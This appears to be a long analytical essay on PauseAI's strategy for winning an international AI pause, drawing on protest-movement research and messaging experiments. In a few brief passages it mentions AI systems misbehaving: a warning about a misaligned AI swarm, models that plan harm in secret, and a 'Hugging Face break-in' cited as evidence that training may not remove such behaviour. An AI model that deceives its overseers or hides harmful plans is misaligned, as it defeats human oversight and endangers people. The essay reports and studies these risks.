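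Insiders have therefore won a lot of attention in Britain but no binding law. PauseAI would blame a lack of pressure from voters. But by lgonza's estimate, ControlAI's signatories make up only about 9% of British parliamentarians, and roughly half the politicians it briefed did not sign. Many may be unconvinced, in which case more briefings could help as much as more pressure from voters.

### Can voters influence this decision?

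Sceptics doubt that public opinion has much influence over a few powerful people in Washington and Beijing. One reader of PauseAI's post pointed to a US executive ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, which no constituency had demanded. Fournes, who runs PauseAI, conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure. But he argued that they will not agree to a lasting international pause without it, because a pause would restrict a powerful industry and require years of commitment. He added that a president can quickly undo a predecessor's actions. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, for example.

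Da Rui and Fournes also admit that governments have reached international moratoria without a strong constituency, such as the one on human cloning. They think AI is different because companies and states have much more to gain from continuing to develop it. That is reasonable, and cloning is a weak precedent anyway because the UN's 2005 declaration is not binding.

An experiment Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole published in 2015 provides direct evidence that contact from constituents can change votes. Constituents contacted randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and those legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it than the control group. Unlike AI regulation, though, that bill faced no opposition from a rich industry and no warnings that it would benefit China.

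PauseAI's volunteers report similar effects on a small scale. One in Australia heard from a politician's staff that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, and another, in Tasmania, was offered a meeting after a single letter. If politicians hear almost nothing about AI, the first few letters may be unusually effective, and later ones will matter less.

The movement's location is a harder problem. PauseAI has no groups in the United States or China, where companies build the leading models, although a separate organization, PauseAI US, campaigns in the United States. One potential donor guessed that a treaty would be about three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for this. PauseAI's Australian volunteers replied that smaller countries could propose terms that neither superpower would see as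 surrender. Finland's appeal shows that such countries will make proposals, but neither superpower signed it.

### Is there enough time?

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British group, told Transformer he was encouraged by the campaign against the slave trade, which changed British opinion quickly. But the campaign took 20 years to get the trade banned by law. If Amodei's warning about a misaligned swarm is right, a movement today would have a year at most.

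Fournes is more than 80% confident that PauseAI could build "a large, aligned and effective movement in under two years" with ten times the resources. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer. If ten times the resources brought ten times as many applicants, and all of them stayed, PauseAI would gain 48,000 volunteers in two years, or about 3,200 in each of 15 countries. According to lgonza's analysis, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs during Friends of the Earth's campaign for a British climate law. That campaign had more than 100 organisations behind it and still took three and a half years.

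Da Rui and Fournes expect growth to speed up as organisers train other organisers. They cite research finding that applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, were more likely to take part if they knew others who were going. They also hope for what the writers Mark and Paul Engler call a "moment of the whirlwind", when an event brings in far more people than a movement has ever had, which does happen, but not at a time organisers can choose.

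Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, were less optimistic in June 2025. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, they named five things a movement needs: grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. They thought people had grievances about AI, but scattered ones, and that there had not yet been a trigger event. By December 2026 the break-ins had provided an alarming event, though they had not brought crowds onto the streets, and the bills in Congress had created a political opportunity. The movement still lacked money and a widely trusted leader.

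A new movement is therefore most useful if the danger is years away but not decades. If Amodei is right about the swarm, PauseAI will probably be too late to do much. If superintelligence is decades away, campaigners could wait until AI had caused more visible harm and recruiting was easier, but that would also give companies more time to make governments depend on their systems.

### Is a pause the right demand?

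AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a global pause was unattainable and that a pause in only some countries would do harm.

- Safety researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems, so stopping at GPT-4 would leave them speculating about models they could not study.
- Chips would keep improving during a pause. When it ended, companies could suddenly train much stronger models, leaving less time to notice and correct mistakes. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang.
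- Research would move to countries with looser rules, or underground, and the least cautious researchers would follow it.

Belrose's worry about safety research was better justified in 2023 than it is now, because today's models misbehave enough to give researchers plenty to study. She also thought that training would "almost surely" make a model less likely to plan harm in secret. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to be less confident that training removes bad behaviour.

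The overhang depends on how long a pause lasts. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which gives about 1.7 times as much after two years, 16 times after ten and 256 times after twenty. Researchers might also discover better training methods during even a short pause. Most of this objection therefore applies to an indefinite pause but not to a short one that ends gradually.

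PauseAI responds to the worry about other countries by demanding only a treaty, not a halt by one country. Belrose had already predicted that governments would be too tempted by AI's economic and military benefits to sign or comply with one, so campaigners would end up with national laws whatever they asked for. Some critics defended a national pause as a temporary step towards stronger international rules, but Belrose answered that they could not assume those rules would follow. The proposals that reached legislatures in 2026 give her some support. Sobel's bill would ban superintelligence in Britain, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes an American bill with prison terms of up to 20 years.

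Belrose also feared that a world authority strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites without governing the countries they are in, and a treaty covering a few dozen huge data centres might work similarly. But as chips got cheaper, smaller sites could train dangerous models, and inspectors would need access to more of them. This is another reason to treat a two-year pause and an indefinite one as different proposals. PauseAI wants no superintelligence until people know how to control it, which could take any length of time.

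Some people who share PauseAI's concerns would rather ask for something other than a pause. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, points out that people who oppose new housing near their homes rarely say so. Instead, they ask for it to be affordable and to leave room for birds, which are hard demands to argue with. By the same logic, campaigners might slow AI more by demanding safety tests that companies would struggle to pass. This could work, but campaigners would be hiding their real aim and could lose people's trust if it came out.

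Da Rui and Fournes reply that a pause is a means to an end. They say a movement cannot rally behind a long list of hedged options, but a constituency that cares about catastrophe would help any serious safety law. They also say they would switch to a better demand if one appeared. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, doubts that a mass movement can switch. He argues that supporters commit to a specific demand and see a change of plan as betrayal. Safety policy has to change often because the technology does, and a movement built around stopping at GPT-4's level would already be obsolete. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but AI has no comparable measure of extinction risk.

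Leicht's objection applies most strongly to technical thresholds. The demand "Do not build superintelligence until it is safe" has held up much better than "stop at GPT-4". But the looser a demand is, the more easily a politician can satisfy its supporters with a weak law named after it.

### Would the movement stay on course?

Da Rui and Fournes list five ways their movement could fail.

| What could go wrong | Early sign | PauseAI's safeguard |
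|---|---|---|
| People see it as a Western pause that lets China win | Supporters of racing quote PauseAI's own material | Demand only a treaty, and build groups in Asia |
| People see it as hostile to technology | Supporters describe themselves as anti-tech | Keep a positive message and keep away from general anti-AI groups |
| It drifts or outsiders take it over | Local groups depart from shared values | A charter, a code of conduct and a brand licence the centre can withdraw |
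| The public associates it with violence | Somebody close to it defends or uses violence | Insist on non-violence and publicly disown offenders |
| It takes money from better projects | Its donors would otherwise have paid for valuable work | Find new donors, and scale back or merge if others do more good |

Some of these early signs have already appeared. One of the founders of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. The group tries to bring conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction. According to one participant in a London march in February 2026, PauseAI's speaker did not mention existential risk. The same participant disputed the claim that, at the assembly afterwards, people worried about present harms had come to support a pause "of their own accord". The participant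 said the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand, and people at the tables only read out lists of concerns.

Broad recruitment makes a movement more likely to drift. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that extinction was a good subject for ControlAI's meetings with politicians but is a poor one for mobilising the public. If so, a movement will grow fastest by talking about jobs, children and data centres, and its newest members will want results on those issues. Leicht prefers small groups that each represent one constituency, such as artists or young people. Their narrower aims would leave less room for drift, but nobody would be responsible for working on extinction risk.

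PauseAI's safeguards only cover groups that use its licence. PauseAI US is legally separate, but most people will not know that. Several readers of the post criticised it for saying so little about the American group. Its director, Elmore, publicly attacks people in AI safety for working or mixing with AI companies. One policy advocate called her attacks personal and unwarranted, while an employee of PauseAI US defended telling people that such work is morally wrong. An organiser who wants supporters to look worthy and united can do little about a quarrel with an organisation that has almost the same name.

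Partisanship may be even harder to prevent. In 2023 Elmore dreaded that Trump would adopt the slogan "Pause AI" and his opponents would start defending faster development. The opposite now looks more likely in the United States. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives took up the ban in September, with Senator Bernie Sanders urging candidates to talk about it. One contributor to the discussion of *Shift resources to advocacy now* considered bipartisan advocacy harmless. That may be true of what campaigners themselves say, but they cannot choose which politicians repeat it.

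Britain shows that polarisation is avoidable, at least while few politicians are involved. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians all signed the September letter. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) describes similar demands from an MP for Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. Depending on one party is also risky because that party may lose an election. The Conservative Environment Network's caucus once had more than 130 MPs but had 49 after the 2024 election, by lgonza's count.

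Skilled outsiders could also take control of a movement's supporters. One reader of PauseAI's post imagined AI companies setting up a sham self-regulator and using it to ban everyone else's research while continuing their own. The reader cited the Interstate Commerce Commission as a precedent. Congress created it in 1887 to restrain American railways, and some historians think the railways ended up using it to suppress competition. PauseAI's organisers answered that trained members with a clear demand would notice such a trick, and that worried people with no organisation would be easier to mislead. One volunteer recalled a colleague from the climate movement spotting this risk in a proposal within minutes. That is reassuring, but one meeting is little evidence of how a movement of millions would respond.

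Leicht thinks organising could weaken existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so partly because the opposition to it looked spontaneous. If safety groups had visibly organised that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as the work of a few donors. But opponents of these groups, such as Sacks, make that kind of accusation anyway, so staying unorganised gives little protection.

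Violence could do the most damage. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. Leicht would expect the public to blame everyone who works on AI safety. Transformer's article suggests that organised politics gives frightened people a better alternative to violence. Both views are plausible, and one attack is too little evidence to settle the question.

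### Could the money do more good elsewhere?

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 between its founding in 2023 and mid-2026, and it wants about $1 million a year to expand. The best-documented health charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, so two years of that funding, or $2 million, could save about 400 people if it went to them instead. If the extinction risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, PauseAI would need to remove only about one part in 78,000 of that risk to save as many people in expectation.

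Almost any project that aims to prevent extinction looks good by this method, and a movement that increased the risk by one part in 78,000 would do as much harm as one that reduced it by that amount would do good. Donors therefore have to compare PauseAI with other attempts to reduce the same risk. Fournes considers PauseAI the best value available. The analysis lgonza co-wrote puts ControlAI, which has about ten times PauseAI's budget, among the most cost-effective options. Both judgements come from people close to the organisation they recommend, and neither shows how much either group has reduced the risk.

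PauseAI's best financial argument is that hardly anyone else is funding this kind of work, so the first million dollars should achieve more than the tenth. It also hopes to attract donors who would never have supported technical research. But PauseAI made its appeal on forums read mainly by people who already fund AI safety, so the money it raises there could easily come from what they would have given to other projects.

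### Which premises rest on evidence?

The claim that politicians lack an electoral reason to act has the most support, from both polls on AI and research on disaster spending. The Michigan experiment makes it plausible that constituents could give them that reason, though nobody has tested this on a law that would cost a powerful industry billions.

The claim that experts have already made their case is only partly true. They have convinced 20 governments to ask for mandatory testing, but not the White House or most British parliamentarians. The evidence is mixed on whether a constituency must exist before a crisis. Members of Congress wrote three strong bills within months of the break-ins without a mass movement behind them. If those bills fail for lack of votes, PauseAI's explanation will seem more plausible than it does now.

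PauseAI believes it can grow very fast, avoid partisanship and keep millions of people focused on the risk of extinction. This is mostly hope, because although its rules are sensible for a small organisation, it has no experience of running a large one.

Campaigners could test the central claim cheaply. ControlAI could brief 200 legislators, and PauseAI could ask constituents to contact a randomly chosen half of them. If the contacted legislators then sponsored more bills than the rest, donors would have better evidence than a single conversation in Brussels provides.

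## Have protest movements changed policy on dangerous technologies?

European governments stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in 1998, two years after protests against them began to spread. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, 48 years after protesters occupied the site of a planned one. AI campaigners would like to achieve similar results, but a protest does not necessarily cause the policy that follows it. A nuclear accident, for example, can both prompt protests and change ministers' minds, in which case the ministers might have acted without the protests.

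Comparing places with large and small protests doesn't solve this problem, because a town where thousands attend a rally against taxes probably already had many voters who disliked taxes. Researchers can't choose at random which towns hold big rallies, but rain can have a similar effect because it keeps people at home whatever their politics.

### The Tea Party's wet and dry rallies

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for US tax returns, a new conservative movement called the Tea Party held rallies in 542 counties, and between 440,000 and 810,000 people came. In *Do Political Protests Matter*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) compared counties where at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day with counties that stayed drier. They adjusted for how likely each county was to have rain in April, so they were comparing similar places that happened to get different weather. The two groups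 of counties had voted similarly in 2008.

Rain roughly halved attendance, reducing it by 0.082% of a county's population. In the elections to the House of Representatives 18 months later, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in the dry counties. Dividing one figure by the other gives the number of votes that each additional protester brought in:

extra Republican votes per extra protester = 1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 13

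The margin of error is wide, from about 4 to 21, but even the low end implies that protesters influenced people who had not attended. Politicians already in office also changed their behavior. A conservative group scored 24 House votes in 2010, and members from dry districts took the conservative side on about one more of them than members from rainy districts did. Democratic members from dry districts were also about 9 percentage points more likely to retire.

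Madestam and colleagues doubt that politicians were simply learning what voters thought, since a crowd that is small because of rain doesn't reflect local opinion. They think the rallies mattered because people met there and carried on organising. By the following year, counties where it hadn't rained on the rallies had about 13% more local organisers, and their 2010 rallies were roughly twice as large as they would otherwise have been. This is good evidence for PauseAI's belief that early recruits bring in later ones.

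The method works only if rain on the day of the rallies affected votes solely through the rallies. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and counted 194 potential violations of this assumption in research that relies on the weather. For example, rain affects harvests, moods and travel, and any of these might affect politics. Madestam and colleagues repeated their analysis using rain on other days between 1980 and 2008, and no other day showed as large a combined effect. This partly answers the objection, because if rain changed votes through people's moods, for instance, it should have done so on other days too. But rain on the day of the rallies may have discouraged reporters as well as protesters, so some of the effect could have come from news coverage rather than attendance.

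Unlike AI campaigners, the Tea Party also had rich backers, friendly television presenters, and a Republican Party ready to adopt its demands. Neither major US party has adopted AI safety as its cause.

### Peaceful and violent civil rights protests

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studied a harder case, the Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, in which a minority with little power had to persuade a hostile majority. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, after months of marches and televised police attacks on protesters, 48% did. This suggests that protest can raise public concern about an issue much faster than ordinary politics usually does. Concern about civil rights fell almost as quickly as it had risen, but Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964. When Gallup asked a similar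 question in September 2026, 1% named technology.

Wasow measured the effect on votes by comparing counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with similar counties further away. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby peaceful protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by between 2.2 and 5.4 points. The Democrats were by then the party more closely associated with civil rights, so violence appears to have helped the protesters' opponents.

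Wasow also used rainfall to study the week after the murder of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, when most of that month's 137 violent protests took place. Places with less rain had more violence, and the Democrats did 5.6 to 7.9 points worse there in November. Rain earlier or later in April had no clear effect. He then simulated the election 10,000 times without the violence, using a smaller effect of about 2 points. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who narrowly lost to Richard Nixon, won about three-quarters of the simulations.

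These estimates are less certain than they look. Wasow found a Democratic loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points when he compared counties near the April 1968 violence with other counties and did not use rainfall. His rainfall estimate is more than three times as large, which may be because rain affected votes other than through the violence, as Mellon warns. His estimate for peaceful protests does not use rainfall, so it depends on how well he matched counties.

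The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted by Blei, urges caution about applying these results today, because racial tension was then near its twentieth-century peak and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and his colleagues also found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, local voters became more willing to pay for public schools. Violence may sometimes win concessions, but the larger national study suggests it is a poor strategy for a movement that needs to persuade the majority.

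### Is 3.5% of the population enough?

Activists often claim that no government can resist a movement once 3.5% of the population takes part. The claim comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Extinction Rebellion, the climate group that blocked bridges and roads in London, built its strategy around the 3.5% figure. In the United States, 3.5% would be about 12 million people, and in Britain about 2.4 million.

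Matthews, a member of Extinction Rebellion, explains in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (2020) why the 3.5% rule doesn't fit the group. Chenoweth and Stephan's data cover 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all of which aimed to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or create a separate state. The data exclude campaigns to change a law in a democracy. PBS (2023) notes that causes such as civil rights and women's suffrage were left out because it is harder to say whether they succeeded or failed.

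The figure counts only people who took part in a single peak event, such as a mass demonstration, according to the Commons Library, an online collection of resources for activists. Those people usually represented a much larger number of sympathisers, so a movement that brought out 3.5% of the population without winning over anyone else would not be in the same position. Chenoweth, who formulated the rule, calls it a description of past movements rather than a recipe in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024). Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, and an uprising in Bahrain failed although more than 6% of the population took part.

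The New European also cites Hong Kong, where organisers said two million people, more than a quarter of the population, marched for democracy in 2019. The police estimate for the largest march was 338,000, which is still about 4.5% of the population. The government withdrew the extradition bill that had started the protests but refused free elections, and Beijing imposed a harsh security law the following year.

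Mass protest threatens a dictator mainly because soldiers, police and officials may stop obeying orders. An elected government that refuses to regulate AI does not face that threat. It can claim a mandate from voters, and it will lose power only if enough of them change their minds by the next election. The Tea Party seems to have changed how both the public and members of Congress voted, although at most about 0.3% of Americans attended its first big rallies. For a movement seeking regulation, where supporters live and whether they keep organising probably matter more than reaching a set percentage of the national population.

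### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. Two years later as many as a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York, and voters backed the proposal in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in its favour.

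The freeze itself never happened. The Senate rejected it, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986. Polls found that around 70% of Americans supported a freeze, but in 1984 Ronald Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed it. A policy could be very popular without deciding many votes, as with AI today.

Reagan did change his approach to the Soviet Union. In April 1982 he told people protesting nuclear war "I'm with you", although later that year he claimed foreign agents were manipulating the nuclear freeze campaign. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. In 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished all American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles.

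Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a history of the world disarmament movement, gives them a great deal. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, concluded more narrowly that public pressure helped bring the Reagan administration to the negotiating table earlier than it wanted. But Paul Lettow has shown that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years. Beth Fischer dates his change of policy to late 1983, when a NATO exercise alarmed the Soviet leadership and Reagan learned how close the two sides might have come to war. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, which had little to do with American protesters, also made agreement far easier. Many conservatives believe that Reagan's military build-up, which the protesters opposed, forced the Soviets to negotiate.

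Knopf's conclusion fits the dates best. Strategic arms talks opened in June 1982, while the freeze campaign was near its height, before the NATO exercise and long before Gorbachev took power. The protesters can therefore claim some credit for starting the talks, but less for the treaty that followed five years later.

The freeze campaign may also have encouraged the Strategic Defense Initiative, which its supporters hated. Reagan announced this plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, partly from space, in March 1983. The journalist Frances FitzGerald argued that it was partly an answer to the freeze, because it offered frightened voters protection without a treaty. It later became one of the main obstacles to an agreement with Gorbachev. A politician under pressure to make AI safe might likewise choose a huge programme to build "safe" superintelligence first.

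### GM crops in Europe

European campaigners against GM crops wanted bans and clear labels, and they got much of this within about three years, without enormous marches. In one typical action, 28 Greenpeace volunteers cut down part of a field of experimental maize in Norfolk in July 1999. A jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

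British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products in March 1998. The EU stopped granting new GM approvals that October, and in June 1999 five European governments announced that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules. The halt lasted until 2004, by which time the EU had introduced tougher rules on labelling and tracing. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on only about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

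The campaigners were also lucky. In March 1996, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating beef infected with mad cow disease. The admission made official reassurances about food much harder to believe, even though mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. EU rules also helped, because a few governments could hold up approvals for everyone, and Green parties were in government in several countries. Some economists suspect that the rules also suited European pesticide makers, who risked losing sales to American seeds.

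The sociologists Rachel Schurman and William Munro compared Britain with the United States to find out why similar campaigns against genetically modified food had such different results. They stressed the structure of the food industry. A few supermarket chains dominated British food sales and competed on their reputations, so activists could frighten them into dropping an ingredient that brought them little benefit. The seed companies had more to lose and resisted. In 1998 Monsanto, one of the largest, spent about $5 million on a European advertising campaign, but the supermarkets still dropped its products.

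Of the three technologies, GM food is the clearest case of protesters getting results. Mad cow disease and EU rules explain why Europe was receptive, but not why supermarkets and governments turned against GM food in particular. The case is also a warning that a movement can succeed without being right about the danger, and can do harm. Major scientific reviews have found that approved GM foods are no riskier to eat than ordinary ones. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues that European opposition helped keep useful crops out of Africa, where some governments feared losing exports to Europe. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a famine.

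The halt also moved GM farming abroad more than it reduced Europe's use of GM crops. Europe's livestock still eat large amounts of imported soya, most of it genetically modified. In 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled, in a case brought by the United States, Canada and Argentina, that the delay in approvals had broken trade rules.

### Nuclear power in Germany and France

In February 1975, people from the villages around Wyhl, in south-west Germany, occupied the site of a planned reactor. About 28,000 people soon joined them, and the plant was never built. The protests that followed helped create the Green Party. After the Greens entered the national government in 1998, they and the Social Democrats passed a law to phase out nuclear power. In 2010 the conservative chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives, which analysts expected to bring the owners about €73 billion in extra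 profits.

Six months later, in March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Merkel suspended the extension within four days and shut down the oldest reactors. About 250,000 people marched against nuclear power on 26 March, nearly two weeks after Merkel's decision, so the march can't have caused it. The movement's earlier work is a better explanation. Most Germans already distrusted nuclear power, and the Greens were challenging Merkel's party in an important state election due on 27 March. Her party won the most votes, but the Greens took over the state government in coalition with the Social Democrats. Britain and France kept their reactors running after the same disaster. Fukushima therefore supports PauseAI's claim that a constituency should exist before a crisis.

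France shows that protest alone is not enough to change policy. In July 1977 about 60,000 people marched against a new type of reactor at Creys-Malville. A police grenade killed one protester, and the government finished the reactor anyway. In 1986 the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States. He argued that their success depended heavily on how easily outsiders could influence or obstruct decisions. French protesters faced a centralised state that owned the electricity company, while West German protesters could use courts and state governments. In the United States, protesters' lawsuits added to delays, though utilities were already cancelling reactors for economic reasons.

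Germany's closures probably caused deaths. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal power replaced much of the lost nuclear output, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The estimate depends on what Germany would otherwise have burned, and renewable energy has since replaced much of the coal. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors open only three and a half months longer than planned. This illustrates Leicht's worry that a movement cannot change its demand when circumstances change, because the Greens had been founded partly to close those reactors.

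### Do extreme groups help moderate ones?

Movements usually contain groups that disagree about tactics. The radical flank effect is the change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its more extreme ones. It could be positive if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable, or negative if the public blames the whole movement for what the extremists do.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people to test whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Participants read about a moderate group campaigning for animal rights or against climate change, and the researchers varied only the description of a second group. People supported the moderate group more when the second group used tactics such as property destruction or violence. Extreme demands alone did not have this effect.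 The researchers concluded that the contrast helped the moderates by making them seem less radical.

Participants in those experiments read short descriptions of invented groups and answered questions immediately. A 2024 study by Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same effect after a real protest. In November 2022, supporters of Just Stop Oil, which wanted Britain to end new oil and gas projects, climbed gantries over the motorway around London and stopped traffic for several days. Ostarek's team surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

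The rise is small, and the study had no comparison group because everyone surveyed could have heard about the blockade. People who started to notice one climate group may also have been paying more attention to climate change in general. Ostarek worked at Social Change Lab, which has polled the public about the effects of protests. Its staff have argued for an AI safety movement, so independent researchers should repeat the study.

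In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt reports preliminary results from a recent British trial that used 100 news articles about real disruptive protests. The researchers chose the articles at random from two years of mainstream coverage, with widely read ones more likely to be picked. They compared 2,573 people who each read one article with 649 who read none.

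| Measure | Without an article | Change among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top national problem | 13% | up 13% |
| Supported three environmental policies on average | 47% | up 3% |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | down 5% |
| Concern about climate change; intention to act | not given | no measurable change |

Vandeweerdt describes the effects as weak, so the first row probably means a rise from 13% to about 15% rather than to 26%. Readers became slightly more favourable to the policies and slightly less willing to identify with environmentalists. This trade may suit a group that wants a law better than one that needs new members. Of 12 colleagues the researchers polled, six thought the policy result mattered more, one chose the identity result, and five were undecided. It is also unknown whether the effects of many articles add up over months or fade within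 days.

None of this research supports violence. Simpson and his colleagues found that violent groups made moderate ones look better, but they measured sympathy for a separate organisation, not whether a movement won. The Commons Library summarises Chenoweth's finding that organised armed violence alongside a mostly peaceful movement appears to reduce the movement's chances of success. Moderate groups also benefit from the contrast only if people can tell them apart from violent ones. Few people could tell PauseAI from PauseAI US, let alone from an unaffiliated person who attacks an executive's home.

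### How closely do these cases resemble AI?

Protesters against nuclear weapons could show people photographs of Hiroshima, but AI campaigners are warning about a loss of control that nobody has seen. Waging Nonviolence notes that a future of machines surpassing humans is hard to imagine, emotionally as well as literally. The best precedent for campaigning against an unseen harm is GM crops, since Europeans turned against GM food without any accident that harmed consumers. But Europeans had just learned from mad cow disease that beef could kill them, and they put food in their own bodies, while extinction is much further from daily life.

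AI is also more useful to the public than GM crops were. European shoppers gained almost nothing from GM soya, so avoiding it was easy. The same Social Change Lab article, from June 2025, described people as "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". Polls from 2026 suggest this is no longer true in the United States, but many people who dislike AI still use it. A pause would leave existing models available, so users would lose only improvements they had not yet seen. Campaigners would have to make that clear, because opponents will accuse them of wanting to take people's tools away.

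Activists against GM crops succeeded by pressing supermarkets rather than Monsanto, even though Monsanto was one of only a few seed companies. The small number of companies developing the most capable AI models also looks like an advantage for campaigners, but they might similarly target large business customers, which can choose between suppliers and worry about their reputations. However, customers who depend on AI to cut their costs will be much less willing to give it up than supermarkets were to give up GM soya.

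The companies' own staff may be easier to win over. Belfield (2020) argued in *Activism by the AI Community* that AI researchers had unusual bargaining power because demand for them exceeded supply. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI, and by June Google had said it would not renew the contract. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. The employees had changed their own company's conduct for a few years but had not stopped the project. The statement by more than 1,200 staff in July 2026 suggests that they could still be powerful allies in a campaign to slow AI, but they will lose that power if AI systems can do most of their research.

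The biggest difference from AI is that Europe and Germany could act alone. Europeans could refuse to grow GM crops whatever American farmers did, and Germany could close its own reactors. Neither could protect itself from a dangerous AI system by banning its development at home, because a system trained in Texas or Beijing could cause harm anywhere. The nuclear freeze campaign was the only one of these that needed agreement between rival powers, as an AI pause would, and it never won the freeze. A freeze would also have been easier to verify than an AI pause, because satellites could count missile silos, while inspectors would need to know what a data centre's chips were doing.

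## Which messages move people to act?

Two studies tested which warnings about AI harms made people most willing to act, and warnings about extinction came last in both. Some campaigners have concluded they should talk about jobs, children or the environment instead. The studies are decent evidence that extinction is a poor opening message for most people, but much weaker evidence about which message would build a lasting movement or produce a law that reduces the risk of losing control of AI.

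### Two tests that put extinction last

In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plans in advance so that they could not pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. They scored each harm on an index of willingness to act, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job loss, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction.

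The essay does not explain how the lab calculated the index, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the strongest message at 100 and scored the others relative to it, so a score of 14 would not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Suppose 25% would act after reading nothing, 30% after reading about environmental harm and 25.7% after reading about extinction. If the index measures the gain over reading nothing, extinction scores 14 (0.7 ÷ 5), although the two messages are only about four percentage points apart. If it instead compares the raw percentages, with environmental harm still at 30%, a score of 14 would mean that only about 4% were willing to act after reading about extinction. The order of the harms is therefore more informative than the gaps between their scores.

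By the end of the experiment, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This figure combines people who read about different harms, so we can't tell from it which harm persuaded them. The lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But people who are already politically active may get angry more easily, in which case making other people angry would not lead them to act.

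In an American study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages at random and asked which was most compelling and which was least. This forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important. Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk slightly higher, in fourth place.

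The extinction messages ranked last, but they may still have moved some people, since a ranking only compares messages with each other. The test also measured how compelling people found the messages, not whether they acted on them. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI's risks, and one of their co-authors works for Blue State, a campaign agency. Trippenbach and Scala want rules that reduce the risk of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to make that message look weak. But they had already concluded from an earlier survey that jobs and relationships were the best subjects, and they say the message test validated that view.

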